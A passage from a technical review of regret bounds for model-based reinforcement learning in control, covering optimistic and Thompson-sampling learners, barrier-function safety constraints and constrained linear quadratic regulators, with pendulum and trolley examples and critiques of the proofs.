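- The features are known and describe the unknown dynamics exactly, with one fixed W* throughout learning.
- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step and of known size, and the learner knows the size of W*, which it needs to set λ.
- Every episode starts from the same state.
- Costs are never negative, and the mean squared total cost of an episode is at most M for every policy in Π.
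- A planner can solve the optimistic minimization exactly.

Then for every N, with a constant C of at most 20,

E[Regret(N)] ≤ C √( γ(γ + n + log N + H) ) · √( M·H·N )

The information gain γ is the largest expected value of log(det V_N / det V₀) that any learning algorithm could produce. With r features of bounded length, γ is about r log N. The list of features can be infinite, provided γ grows slowly enough.

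If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, M is at most H², and the bound is of order √(r(r + n + H)H³N). For the pendulum, with three features, two state variables and 200 steps per episode, the average bound per episode falls below the trivial limit of 200 after about 120,000 episodes. OptCMDP on a grid needed 40 trillion, so knowing the right three features greatly reduces the number of episodes. But 120,000 is still far too many for a real robot, and a constant factor of 20 in the bound would multiply that number by 400. Kakade and colleagues suspect that the dependence on H can be improved from H³ to H² under stronger assumptions.

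They also prove a better bound for tasks where a good policy has a low cost. If the root mean square cost of every policy is at most a fixed multiple of its average cost, as it is for linear policies in linear systems with quadratic costs, the term in √N is proportional to the cost of the best policy rather than to √M. A policy that would make the machine diverge then affects only a term that grows logarithmically.

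Real machines wear out, which violates the assumption of a fixed W* and means that old data no longer describe the machine accurately. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) adapts optimistic learning to this case by fitting the model only to recent episodes.

The planning assumption is the least realistic, because optimistic planning is NP-hard in general and no known efficient algorithm solves every case. Planning is easier for linear systems, where *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) achieves sublinear regret from a good initial guess by solving standard control problems with a modified cost.

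### Planning with a random plausible model

Thompson sampling avoids the search over models. Before each episode, the learner draws one set of weights from a Gaussian centred on Ŵₖ, with a spread set by Vₖ⁻¹, and plans as if those weights were true. If the robot's uncertainty about the carpet route has a standard deviation of 2 seconds, a draw is below 10 seconds 16% of the time, so the robot tries the carpet in about one episode out of six. It explores less as its uncertainty shrinks.

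Each episode now takes only ordinary planning, but the key inequality in the proof can fail, because J(πₖ; Wₖ) can exceed J(π*; W*) when the randomly drawn model is unfavourable. The usual remedy is to assume that W* was itself drawn from the learner's prior. Given the data, W* and Wₖ then have the same distribution, so the two costs are equal on average and the rest of the proof can proceed. The resulting bound is on Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over systems drawn from the prior. It can hold even if regret is high on some of those systems, whereas the bound for LC³ applies to every system that meets its assumptions.

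*Learning-based Control of Unknown Linear Systems with Thompson Sampling* (Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain, 2017) gave the first bound of order √T on Bayesian regret for linear systems with quadratic costs, under conditions on the prior. *A modified Thompson sampling-based learning algorithm for unknown linear systems* (2021) obtains the same rate under a much milder condition. Kakade and colleagues only conjecture that such a bound holds for LC³'s nonlinear setting.

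*No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues, 2025) bounds regret for nonlinear systems whose dynamics and rewards are drawn at random from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. The bound also requires the value function, the best total reward obtainable from each state, to have bounded first and second derivatives, which rules out many tasks with contacts or sudden failures. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is of order √(NH) for a very smooth kernel. It grows faster for rougher kernels, for example as (NH)^0.75 for a Matérn kernel of smoothness 1.5 with three input dimensions. The bound holds with high probability instead of on average, but that probability still includes the random draw of the system.

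Their simulations show that a kernel that doesn't match the task can hurt performance. In 200 random systems generated from the same kernel that the learner used, the smoothest kernel gave the lowest regret over 1,000 episodes. But the smoothest kernel did worse than rougher kernels in a maze with a reward only near the goal, because the task was not smooth.

Kakade and colleagues also used Thompson sampling in their experiments, so these don't test LC³ as analysed. Their method ranked first or second of 11 on five of six standard simulated tasks. On two of those five, the pendulum and a reaching task, they had set the spread of the random sampling to zero, so the good results came from regression and planning without deliberate exploration. A maze gave clearer evidence for exploration. With the best setting, the learner always reached the goal within 50 episodes, and took 25 on average.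 Neither random movement nor a method that modelled its uncertainty without exploring to reduce it ever reached the goal.

On the sixth task, a hopping robot, the method ranked seventh. Its final reward was about −1,000, while the same planner with the true model reached about 3,000. The generic features could not represent contact with the ground, and adding more of them did not help much. Better features made the difference on a hard task where a simulated arm and hand with 33 degrees of freedom had to pick up a ball of unknown mass and softness. The learner made no progress with generic features, but it succeeded within ten attempts when the features were the predictions of six simulators, each set up with different guesses about the ball.

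### When regret grows only logarithmically

Much of the regret in these bounds comes from exploration. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can achieve much lower regret if following the best policy produces all the data the learner needs.

One kind of learner explores for K episodes, fits a model, and then uses the best policy for that model in the rest of its N episodes. The squared error of its estimates falls as 1/K. Near the optimum, a small change in policy has almost no effect on cost, so the extra cost per episode is proportional to the squared error and also falls as 1/K. If each exploratory episode adds one unit of regret, the total is roughly K + N/K. This is smallest when K = √N, which gives a regret of 2√N, or 200 for 10,000 episodes. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order √N, apart from logarithmic factors, for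 this method.

If running a nearly optimal policy is as informative as exploring, the learner can improve its estimates in every episode without giving up performance. Its regret in episode k is then about 1/k, and the total after 10,000 episodes is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 9.8.

This requires the optimal policy to be persistently exciting. Let D be the derivative of the predicted next state with respect to the unknown parameters. The average of DᵀD along the optimal policy's paths must be at least μI for some μ > 0, so that any change in the parameters would change the predictions along those paths.

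For small leans, the pendulum fails this condition if its best policy is u = −kθ, because data from that policy cannot separate the strength of gravity from that of the motor. If the motor's strength is known, the same data identify the strength of gravity. Similarly, in linear systems with quadratic costs, the condition generally fails when the effects of state and input are both unknown, and holds when the effect of the input is known. Safety limits can also help by making an otherwise linear policy nonlinear, which matters for the rates in constrained linear systems.

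At larger angles, sin θ differs from θ, so the pendulum's data separate the two strengths, but only slightly. At 0.1 radians, sin θ and θ differ by 0.17%. The condition then holds with a very small μ. Since the regret bound grows with 1/μ, a logarithmic rate may be of little use until N is very large.

Wang and colleagues' algorithm first runs an exploration policy for a number of episodes that grows only as a power of log N. It then plans with its current best estimate of the unknown parameters and corrects that estimate slightly after every episode, without optimism or random draws. Unlike LC³, it allows the dynamics to depend nonlinearly on these parameters, but it needs dynamics and policies that are several times differentiable and an initial policy whose data can identify every parameter.

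In a two-dimensional simulation that met the excitation condition, regret grew roughly as a power of log N over 3,000 episodes. Wang and colleagues also tested a cart balancing a pole, with five unknown parameters and a neural network as the policy. The policy's cost quickly approached that of a network trained on the true model, but the regret did not show a clear logarithmic trend over 300 episodes. They attribute this to noisy cost estimates and imperfect training of the network.

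A learner usually can't check the excitation condition in advance, because it concerns the unknown optimal policy. Wang and colleagues leave open how to design an algorithm that detects whether the condition holds and explores only when necessary.

Both approaches can be dangerous on a machine that can break. The exploration policy may apply random inputs. An optimistic algorithm plans with whichever plausible model makes the task look easiest, and near the pendulum's limit that may be a model in which the motor is strong enough to recover from any lean. Luo and colleagues keep the optimism but restrict the choice to policies that satisfy a barrier condition.

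## A regret bound for learning under a barrier constraint

Luo and colleagues let a learner explore optimistically, as LC³ does, but only with policies that satisfy a barrier condition. They prove that, with high probability, the system never leaves its safe set by more than a small amount, and that expected regret grows as √N. Both results need a fairly accurate model before the first episode.

As before, the model error is a weighted sum of r known features, W*φ(x, u), with unknown weights W*. The noise is Gaussian, and its size is known.

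### The algorithm

The designer supplies a barrier function h, a decay rate η, a cost function, a fixed starting state and N₀ measurements of the model error. The version that Luo and colleagues analyse then works as follows.

1. Fit the weights to the N₀ measurements by ridge regression. This gives an estimate W₀ and a first confidence set B₀, an ellipsoid around W₀.
2. Put the system in its starting state.
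3. Form the current confidence set Bₖ. It contains the models that lie both in B₀ and in the ellipsoid that LC³ would build from all the data so far.
4. For each model W in Bₖ, find the set Π(W) of policies that satisfy the barrier condition under W, with noise margin m, at every state x: h( f(x, π(x)) + Wφ(x, π(x)) ) ≥ (1 − η) h(x) + m.
5. Choose the model Wₖ in Bₖ and the policy πₖ in Π(Wₖ) that together give the lowest expected cost J(π; W).
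6. Run πₖ for H steps, add the new data, update the estimate and return to step 2.

Step 5 is optimistic about safety as well as cost, because the learner checks the barrier condition only under the model it has chosen. Suppose the trolley is 20 centimetres from the wall, η is 0.5, and an unknown slope carries it between 0 and 2 centimetres towards the wall at each step. Leaving noise aside, RL-CBF would allow for the full 2 centimetres and limit the speed to 0.8 metres per second. Luo and colleagues' learner may choose a model with no drift and allow 1 metre per second. If the drift is really 2 centimetres, the trolley ends the step 8 centimetres from the wall, although the barrier condition requires 10. The violation is limited only because the models in B₀ cannot differ much from one another.

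### How model error enters the barrier condition

The safety theorem assumes that every model in B₀ predicts the next state to within a distance ε, at every state and input:

‖(W − W*)φ(x, u)‖ ≤ ε

(Without a subscript, ε is this accuracy and not the noise.) If h has Lipschitz constant L, an error of ε in the predicted state changes h by at most Lε. The margin m covers the noise with probability 1 − δ. A policy that meets the barrier condition under any model in B₀ therefore achieves, on the real system,

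h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ) − Lε

Each step can lose Lε, but the factor (1 − η) shrinks the losses from earlier steps. Applying the inequality t times gives

h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ h(x₀) − Lε [ 1 + (1 − η) + (1 − η)² + … + (1 − η)ᵗ⁻¹ ]

The sum in brackets is a geometric series and never exceeds 1/η, so h never falls below −Lε/η in a run that starts in the safe set. Luo and colleagues state this bound up to a constant factor.

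With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the system can go up to 0.1 beyond its limit. If it starts at the boundary and every error points outward, it can be 0.065 outside after ten steps and almost 0.1 after fifty. The trolley's h is in metres, so a model error of one centimetre per step can take it up to ten centimetres past the limit. With η = 0.5, it can go up to two centimetres past.

This worst case occurs only when extreme noise and extreme model error coincide. Under ordinary noise, most of the margin is unused and can absorb the model error. In the earlier example with η = 0.1, the trolley settled about 45 centimetres from the wall. A model error of one centimetre per step would leave it about 35 centimetres away.

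Raising the margin from m to m + Lε would eliminate the violation, because the extra Lε cancels the loss at each step. But if the model were exact, the trolley would then settle ten centimetres farther from the wall.

The proof also has a gap at the boundary of the safe set. The theorem requires the policy to meet the barrier condition at every state, but the definition of a barrier function guarantees a suitable input only at states inside the safe set. The theorem allows the system to move slightly outside this set, where the policy needs an input that raises h, and the definition doesn't ensure that one exists. An engineer could close this gap by checking the barrier condition on the slightly larger set where h(x) ≥ −Lε/η.

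The guarantee does not improve with more data. The model usually becomes more accurate during learning along the paths the system takes, but the theorem uses the accuracy of B₀ throughout, so the permitted violation is the same in every episode.

### The regret theorem

The regret proof differs from LC³'s in one step. The comparator π* is the best policy that satisfies the barrier condition under the true weights W*. As long as W* is in Bₖ, the pair (π*, W*) is among the learner's options in step 5, so J(πₖ; Wₖ) ≤ J(π*; W*). The rest of the argument carries over. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most of order

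H √( H r (r + n + H) N )

apart from logarithmic factors. This is also LC³'s bound. The barrier adds no factor at all, whereas the bounds for constrained Markov decision processes contain a division by the safety margin of the fallback policy. Luo and colleagues avoid such a factor because their comparator obeys the same barrier and because the N₀ initial measurements supply the knowledge that safety requires.

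With r = 20 features, n = 2 state variables and H = 50 steps, the bound on total regret is about 13,400√N, ignoring constants and logarithms. An episode's cost is at most 50. The bound on average regret falls to 5% of that maximum, or 2.5 per episode, after about 29 million episodes, which would take more than two years of uninterrupted running at 0.05 seconds per step. The pendulum experiment used 50 episodes, for which the bound allows an average regret of about 1,900 per episode, 38 times the maximum possible. The theorem therefore shows that the method eventually learns, but cannot explain how fast the method learned in the experiment.

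The statement about expected regret also needs a small repair. With probability δ, the initial data produce a B₀ that does not contain W*, and the proof then gives no limit on regret. If δ is fixed at 1%, these runs can add as much as 0.01HN to the expected regret, which is linear in N. Kakade and colleagues avoid this by making the failure probabilities of successive ellipsoids sum to at most one half. Luo and colleagues could let δ shrink as 1/√N, which would add only logarithmic factors elsewhere. Another remedy is to bound regret with high probability instead of on average, as *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (2023) does for LC³ when costs are bounded.

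Safety over the whole of learning requires a similar change. Luo and colleagues state their safety result for all N episodes, but their margin covers the noise in only one. If each episode has a 1% risk of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 50 episodes is 39%. To keep the total risk at δ, the designer has to replace δ by δ/N in the margin:

m = Lσ √( 2n ln(HnN/δ) )

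The margin grows as slowly with N as with H. The figures below use H = 50, n = 2, L = 1 and δ = 0.01.

| Episodes covered | Margin, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 7.2 |
| 29 million | 10.3 |

### When the barrier fits only the nominal model

The designer has to construct h from the nominal model, since the true dynamics are unknown. Luo and colleagues assume that a barrier function for the nominal model is also one for the real system. They justify this by assuming that h has the same relative degree in both, meaning that the input first appears in the same time derivative of h.

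The assumption is common in this field. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, used it to teach a Segway to stay within limits on its tilt and tilting speed. They argued that it holds if the real machine has the same actuation capability as the model. They considered a robust barrier instead, but judged that it might be too conservative. In their definition, however, the input may be any real number, so a strong enough input can overcome any disturbance, provided the input affects h at all.

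Luo and colleagues restrict inputs to a set that may be bounded, and there the argument fails. Consider a system whose input moves it by at most 0.1 per step, with the limit at x = 1:

nominal model: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, with |uₜ| ≤ 0.1

real system: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + 0.2

Let h(x) = 1 − x and ignore noise. In the nominal model, u = 0 keeps h constant, so h is a valid barrier. On the real system, x grows by 0.1 even under the lowest allowed input, u = −0.1, so h falls by at least 0.1 at every step under any policy. Starting from h = 0.5, the system crosses the limit by the sixth step. The input has the same effect on h in both systems, so the relative degree is the same. If inputs were unlimited, u = −0.2 would be enough to keep the system within the limit.

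The pendulum experiment comes close to this situation. Luo, Sun and Kapoor's *No-Regret Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, gives the two barriers as h₁ = θ + π/8 and h₂ = 5π/4 − θ. The pendulum may therefore lean up to 22.5 degrees to one side, but on the other it may fall and swing past the bottom.

Suppose the pendulum is at rest at the 22.5-degree limit and a step lasts 0.05 seconds. By the designer's figures, full torque overcomes gravity and moves the next angle inward by only about 0.012 radians. Those figures omit the cosine disturbance, which pushes the angle outward by 0.048 radians. If the real motor were as weak as the designer believes, it could not hold the pendulum at the limit. The real motor is stronger, and at full torque it moves the next angle inward by about 0.05 radians despite gravity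 and the disturbance.

Both barriers also depend only on the angle. If the pendulum reaches the 22.5-degree limit with an outward speed above about 1 radian per second, even the real motor can't keep the next angle within it. No torque is permitted in such states, although the theorem requires a permitted torque in every state. The designer would have to show that the system never reaches them, or choose a barrier that also depends on speed.

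An engineer can use the initial data to replace this assumption with a check. If W₀ predicts every next state to within ε, the check is whether h satisfies the barrier condition under W₀ with a margin of Lε. If it does, h is valid for the real system. The check has to cover every state, so it becomes harder as the number of state variables grows.

### The model the learner starts with

The safety proof depends most heavily on the assumption that every model in B₀ is accurate everywhere. This assumption is much stronger than calibration, which requires only that the confidence set contain the true model. A very wide set can be calibrated and still contain very inaccurate models of the machine. Wendl and colleagues prove sublinear cumulative regret for SOOPER with a calibrated model that may start out uncertain, but SOOPER also has a fallback policy.

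Luo and colleagues support their assumption with a lemma showing that it is enough for N₀ to grow as 1/ε⁴ if the measurements come from states and inputs drawn at random over the whole space. Halving the error then takes 16 times as much data. The lemma guarantees accurate predictions but not accurate weights. For example, if a model had both θ and sin θ as features and the pendulum never leaned far, any division of the weight between them would predict almost equally well, so the data could not determine the correct one.

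For ε = 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is 100 million measurements, again ignoring constants. A machine that takes 20 measurements per second would need 58 days to collect them. Regret excludes this data because it is counted from the first episode. If each measurement had a cost of 1, the total cost of the initial data would be 100 million, while the regret bound for the 29 million episodes that follow is about 72 million.

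Well-chosen data would reduce the number greatly. In the workshop version, Luo and colleagues give the radius of B₀ as

β₀ = √λ ‖W*‖ + σ √( 8n ln 5 + 8r ln(1 + N₀/λ) + 8 ln(1/δ) )

where λ is the ridge penalty. Suppose the features have length 1 and the data cover all r feature directions equally. Two models in B₀ then differ in their predictions by at most 2β₀√(r/N₀), so the required number of measurements grows as 1/ε², apart from a logarithm. With r = 20, n = 2, weights of size 1, noise of 0.01, δ = 0.01 and LC³'s choice of λ, about 300,000 measurements give ε = 0.01. That takes four hours instead of 58 days. But the learner has to be free to apply whichever inputs are most informative.

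Neither calculation shows how to collect the data safely. Sampling states and inputs from the whole space means sometimes leaning the pendulum beyond its limit and pushing it further out at full torque. The theorem covers only what happens after data collection, which may be the most dangerous part of learning for a new robot.

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, identify the same problem in other learning methods. Rich data may require inputs that destabilize the machine, and they call it an open problem to guarantee safety using only data that are feasible to collect. As a first step, they worked out when a filter with an uncertain model has any permitted input at all. Their barrier condition, in continuous time, is

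(nominal dh/dt) + μ(x, u) − βσ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here μ and σ play the same roles as in RL-CBF, but for the error in dh/dt, and β sets the width of the confidence band. Unlike RL-CBF's analysis, this one allows the error to depend on the input. When the estimate of the input's effect is uncertain, σ grows with the size of the input, so a larger input can make the worst case worse.

For example, a car that has rarely braked might have a learned model in which each unit of braking raises dh/dt by 1, with a worst-case error of 1.2. In the worst case, each unit then lowers dh/dt by 0.2, so braking harder doesn't help. If a few gentle taps on the brake reduce the error to 0.3, each unit raises dh/dt by at least 0.7 for every model in the confidence band. If braking is unlimited, enough of it then satisfies the condition. The learner needs to know only the effect of this one input direction, not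 the dynamics everywhere.

*Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) turns this into an algorithm that needs no initial dataset. The algorithm monitors the uncertainty along a backup direction that can keep the system safe. When that uncertainty reaches a critical level, it applies an input in that direction and measures the response. In the paper's cruise control simulation, the car tests its brakes while still far from the vehicle ahead. The paper proves that the car stays safe with high probability, even in regions where it has no earlier data.

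This approach still assumes that h is a valid barrier for the real system, and it has no regret bound. Its proven confidence band is also extremely wide. With 100 measurements, δ = 0.01 and an information gain of 5, the formula for β gives more than 1,000 standard deviations, whereas Cheng and colleagues used two in their experiments.

Taylor and colleagues gather data in episodes. After each episode, they refit the model and give the controller based on it more weight relative to the original controller. This avoids a weakness of collecting all the data in advance, where the improved controller may visit states that the dataset does not cover. But the method becomes safe only as the model improves, so it does not guarantee safety in early episodes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) aims for safety during a single run without resets, and learns the dynamics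 only where near-optimal performance requires it.

### A comparator that obeys the same rule

The regret proof requires the comparator π* to satisfy the same barrier condition as the learner. If π* violated the condition under W*, the learner could not choose it in step 5, and the inequality J(πₖ; Wₖ) ≤ J(π*; W*) could fail.

As the trolley's stopping distances showed, a learner with no regret against this comparator may still do worse than another safe policy. More data won't close this gap, because it comes from the designer's choice of h and η.

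The comparison can also favour the learner, because the comparator must satisfy the barrier condition under the true model, while the learner has to satisfy it only under its chosen model. In the trolley example with η = 0.1, the comparator settles 45 centimetres from the wall, while a learner whose model is wrong by one centimetre per step may settle at 35. If the task rewards being close to the wall, the learner has negative regret because it breaks the barrier condition under the true model. Reporting the smallest value of h alongside the regret would reveal this.

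### The planner in the proof and the planner on the computer

The regret theorem assumes that a planner can carry out step 5 exactly. Optimistic planning is already NP-hard without a safety constraint. Here the set of permitted policies also changes with the model, and each policy has to satisfy the barrier condition at infinitely many states. Luo and colleagues analyse an exact planner but run something simpler, as Kakade and colleagues do.

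Luo and colleagues' implementation uses Thompson sampling instead of searching for the most favourable model. It plans with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many random input sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. A quadratic program then corrects the input to satisfy the barrier condition. They also tighten the barrier constraint beyond what the theorem requires.

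Each of these changes breaks a step in the proofs:

- Thompson sampling loses the optimistic inequality, as it does without a barrier. An unrestricted Gaussian draw can also fall outside B₀, where the safety theorem does not apply.
- The planner considers a finite number of sequences and may miss the best one. Correcting the input afterwards does not generally produce the best policy that satisfies the barrier condition.
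- The quadratic program may have no solution at some states.
- The tighter constraint leaves more room for error, but the comparator may violate it. The learner could then lose a fixed amount in every episode, even with a perfect model.

Some of this gap may be possible to close. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling by H√(γNH), up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the information gain. LC³'s bound is Hγ√(NH), but it holds for every system, not just on average. Previous proofs for Gaussian processes often assumed a bounded state space, which is impossible with Gaussian noise. Flynn and colleagues show that, with high probability, the states a learner visits stay inside a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Their kernel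 must be bounded and Hölder continuous, a mild smoothness condition that the usual choices meet.

Their result has no safety constraint, but the usual argument may extend to one. Given the data, the sampled and true models have the same distribution. The best policy under a barrier condition is a function of the model, so its expected cost would also have the same distribution for both. A complete proof would still have to ensure that the sampled models are accurate enough for the safety theorem and that each has a permitted policy. It would also need an exact planner for the sampled model, as Flynn and colleagues' proof does.

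*SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) keeps optimism but removes the search over models. The learner plans with its average model and adds a reward bonus for visiting states and inputs where that model is uncertain. The bonus is large enough to offset any reward the average model might underestimate, so the total is still optimistic. Planning is then an ordinary control problem with a modified reward. The regret bound is of order Γ^1.5 √N, where Γ is the maximum information gain, and is sublinear when Γ grows slowly enough. On hardware, a radio-controlled car learned a fast parking manoeuvre in 20 episodes.

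SOMBRL has no safety constraint either. Adding a barrier condition could exclude the comparator, which satisfies the condition under the true model but may fail it under the average one. If the average model is accurate to within ε, relaxing the condition by Lε would readmit the comparator. But the relaxation would add to the loss from model error, doubling the worst violation from Lε/η to 2Lε/η.

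### The experiments

Luo and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, the learner had to control a system in an unknown wind field. The total rewards below are for the version without an obstacle.

| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Planner with the true model | −117.57 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | −118.64 |
| Same method without exploration | −152.01 |
| Planner with the nominal model | −159.54 |

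The full method closed 97% of the gap between the nominal model and the true one, while the version without exploration closed only 18%. Both versions update their model after every episode, but the one without exploration always plans with its current best estimate. Most of the improvement in this task therefore came from deliberately trying inputs whose effects were uncertain. The task had no obstacle to avoid, so these figures measure the value of exploration and do not test the barrier.

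The pendulum experiment tests safety more directly. The learner started with the designer's figures of 1.8 for mass and length and trained for 50 episodes. After each episode, Luo and colleagues ran 20 test trials and recorded the total reward and the largest and smallest angles. They averaged the results over four random seeds and ran tests from both a single starting condition and varied ones.

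Their method raised its reward quickly and met the angle limits as learning progressed. The version without exploration improved more slowly. LC³, which has no safety constraint, went far outside the limits. A planner with the exact model but no barrier did too, since its cost function did not account for the limits. A planner with a barrier and the nominal model also broke the limits and earned less reward. Both an accurate model and a barrier were necessary here.

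The angles come from the test trials, so they show how safe the policy was after each update, not how safe the pendulum was during exploration. With only four seeds, the experiment could easily miss rare failures. A direct test of the safety theorem would record the smallest value of h in every training episode and compare it with −Lε/η, using an ε measured for the initial model. It would also count any violations during the N₀ initial measurements.

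## Linear systems: how constraints change the achievable regret

A pendulum near upright is almost a linear system. Such systems are simple enough for researchers to work out how a safety constraint changes regret. The standard problem is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + εₜ

cost at step t = xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ

The learner does not know the matrices A and B. The designer chooses Q and R, which determine how heavily the cost penalizes deviations from the target and large inputs. The learner has one uninterrupted run of T steps, and its regret is its total cost minus T times the comparator's average cost per step. The constrained version adds linear limits at every step on the state and often on the input.

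When the matrices A and B are known and there are no constraints, the best policy is linear, u = −Kx, and a standard equation gives K. With constraints, there is no efficient way to compute the best policy even when A and B are known, as Li, Das and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*. Researchers therefore compare the learner with the best policy of some simpler form.

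### The best possible rate without constraints

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) settled the unconstrained case. With n state variables and p inputs, the lowest achievable regret is of order √(p²nT), up to logarithmic factors. A simple method that doesn't rely on optimism achieves this rate. The learner estimates A and B, applies the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact, and adds a little random noise to its inputs so that it keeps learning.

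This works because small model errors raise the cost only slightly. In the earlier example with one state and one input, where a = b = 1, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the cost is x² + 10u², the best policy has K = 0.27 and an average cost of 3.70 per step. A learner that estimates a as 1.1 chooses K = 0.37, which adds 0.23 to the cost per step. An estimate of 1.05 adds only 0.057. Halving the error divides the added cost by about four because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point.

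Simchowitz and Foster proved that regret must grow faster than logarithmically. Some researchers had conjectured logarithmic growth because the loss is quadratic in the error, and many simpler learning problems with this property have logarithmic regret. As with the pendulum under u = −kθ, a learner cannot identify a and b separately using only data from the best policy. With u = −0.27x, the system above moves on average to (1 − 0.27)x = 0.73x, and so does a system with a = 1.027 and b = 1.1. But the second system has a different best policy, with K = 0.29.

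To tell the two apart, the learner has to deviate from u = −0.27x. The regret a deviation adds and the information it yields both grow with the square of its size, so how the learner spreads its deviations over the run matters little. If the deviations add a total of E to the regret, the remaining model error adds about T/E. The trade-off is the same as in learning by episodes, and regret is again of order √T. For T = 1,000,000, √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per step.

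For every system outside a few degenerate cases, every learning algorithm has regret of at least order √(p²nT) on some nearby system. For a quadrotor model with n = 12 state variables and p = 4 inputs, √(p²n) is about 14, whereas the corresponding factor in the best earlier bound for this kind of method was 64.

The constants are much less informative than the rate. Simchowitz and Foster bound the extra cost per step by 142‖P‖⁸ times the squared model error, where P is the matrix that gives the future cost of starting from each state. In the example, 142‖P‖⁸ is about 5 million, while a direct calculation for small errors in *a* gives a factor of 23.

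### Why a limit can make errors more expensive

Now suppose the state must stay between −2.5 and 2.5, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under u = −Kx, a long run of noise with the same sign can move the state almost 1/K away from zero. With K = 0.27, that distance is 3.7, which is outside the limit. The best linear policy that always respects the limit has K = 0.4 and a cost of 4.06 per step.

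A learner given only the bound a ≤ 1 + e must use K = 0.4 + e to be safe in the worst case. The table compares the resulting loss per step when a is really 1 with that of an unconstrained learner that plans with a = 1 + e.

| Error e | Extra cost without a limit | Extra cost with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.0023 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 0.000023 | 0.0049 |

With the safety limit, dividing the error by ten divides the loss by only about ten. The best safe policy lies on a slope of the cost curve, because a smaller K would lower the cost but be unsafe. Any margin for error therefore raises the cost roughly in proportion to the size of the margin.

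This changes the balance between exploring and performing well. If the learner explores for E steps, each adding about 1 to the regret, its error is about 1/√E, and the safety margin then adds about T/√E over the rest of the run. These two amounts are equal when E = T^(2/3), so regret is of order T^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000 it is 10,000, ten times the unconstrained figure.

The calculation applies to a learner that incurs regret by exploring and then keeps a margin for the remaining error, so it is not a lower bound for all algorithms. A learner could avoid the T^(2/3) rate if its ordinary operation produced the data it needs.

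### Collecting data without breaking the limits

Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, showed how to explore a constrained system safely. The learner starts with rough estimates of A and B and bounds on their errors. It applies a safe policy and adds bounded random noise to each input. Robust constraints on the policy leave enough room for that noise.

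Finding such a policy by searching over K is difficult. After k steps, a disturbance has been multiplied by (A − BK) about k times, so the limits become complicated, nonconvex conditions on K. Dean and colleagues use a technique called system level synthesis, which chooses the response to each disturbance directly:

xₜ = Φ₁εₜ₋₁ + Φ₂εₜ₋₂ + …

uₜ = Ψ₁εₜ₋₁ + Ψ₂εₜ₋₂ + …

The system can produce these responses if Φ₁ is the identity matrix and Φₖ₊₁ = AΦₖ + BΨₖ, and both conditions are linear in the unknowns. The largest value the state can reach is also easy to compute, because it occurs when every disturbance has its maximum size and the most harmful sign. The search is therefore a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. Any solution proves that the system can stay within its limits, so the engineer does not need to construct an invariant set separately.

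Model error acts like additional noise. Dean and colleagues bound its relative size by a number τ below 1. If the system starts at zero, the policy must allow for about 1/(1 − τ) times the real noise. With τ = 0.1, the noise in the example grows from 1 to 1.11, and K must be at least 0.44 instead of 0.4. For small errors, this margin is again proportional to the error.

After exploring, the learner designs a final policy from the improved estimates, and the theory bounds how much worse that policy is than the best safe linear one. Schiffer and Janson credit the paper with a regret bound of order T^(2/3). Li and colleagues call this method offline learning because the policy doesn't improve until learning ends. They add that replacing the policy whenever the estimates improve, which is the obvious way to improve it during the run, may break the constraints.

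### Why switching between safe policies can be unsafe

Li and colleagues also express policies in terms of past disturbances, but keep only the most recent ones:

uₜ = M₁ε̂ₜ₋₁ + M₂ε̂ₜ₋₂ + … + exploration noise

The learner computes an estimate ε̂ of each disturbance by subtracting its model's prediction from the observed state, then clips the result to the known range of the noise. It chooses the matrices M₁, M₂ and so on by solving a quadratic program with linear constraints. A policy that is safe when used permanently may be unsafe just after a switch, because the current state still depends on the previous policy.

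For example, let xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ + εₜ, where the disturbance εₜ is between −1 and 1 and the state must satisfy |xₜ| ≤ 1.5.

- The prompt policy, uₜ = −0.5εₜ₋₁, cancels what remains of each disturbance after one step. The state is then εₜ₋₁ and never exceeds 1.
- The delayed policy, uₜ = −0.25εₜ₋₂, waits one step longer. The state is then εₜ₋₁ + 0.5εₜ₋₂ and never exceeds 1.5.

Both policies are safe. Suppose the learner switches from the prompt policy to the delayed one at step s. The prompt policy has already cancelled the disturbance εₛ₋₂, but the delayed policy cancels it again. The next state is

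xₛ₊₁ = εₛ + 0.5εₛ₋₁ − 0.25εₛ₋₂

which can reach 1.75.

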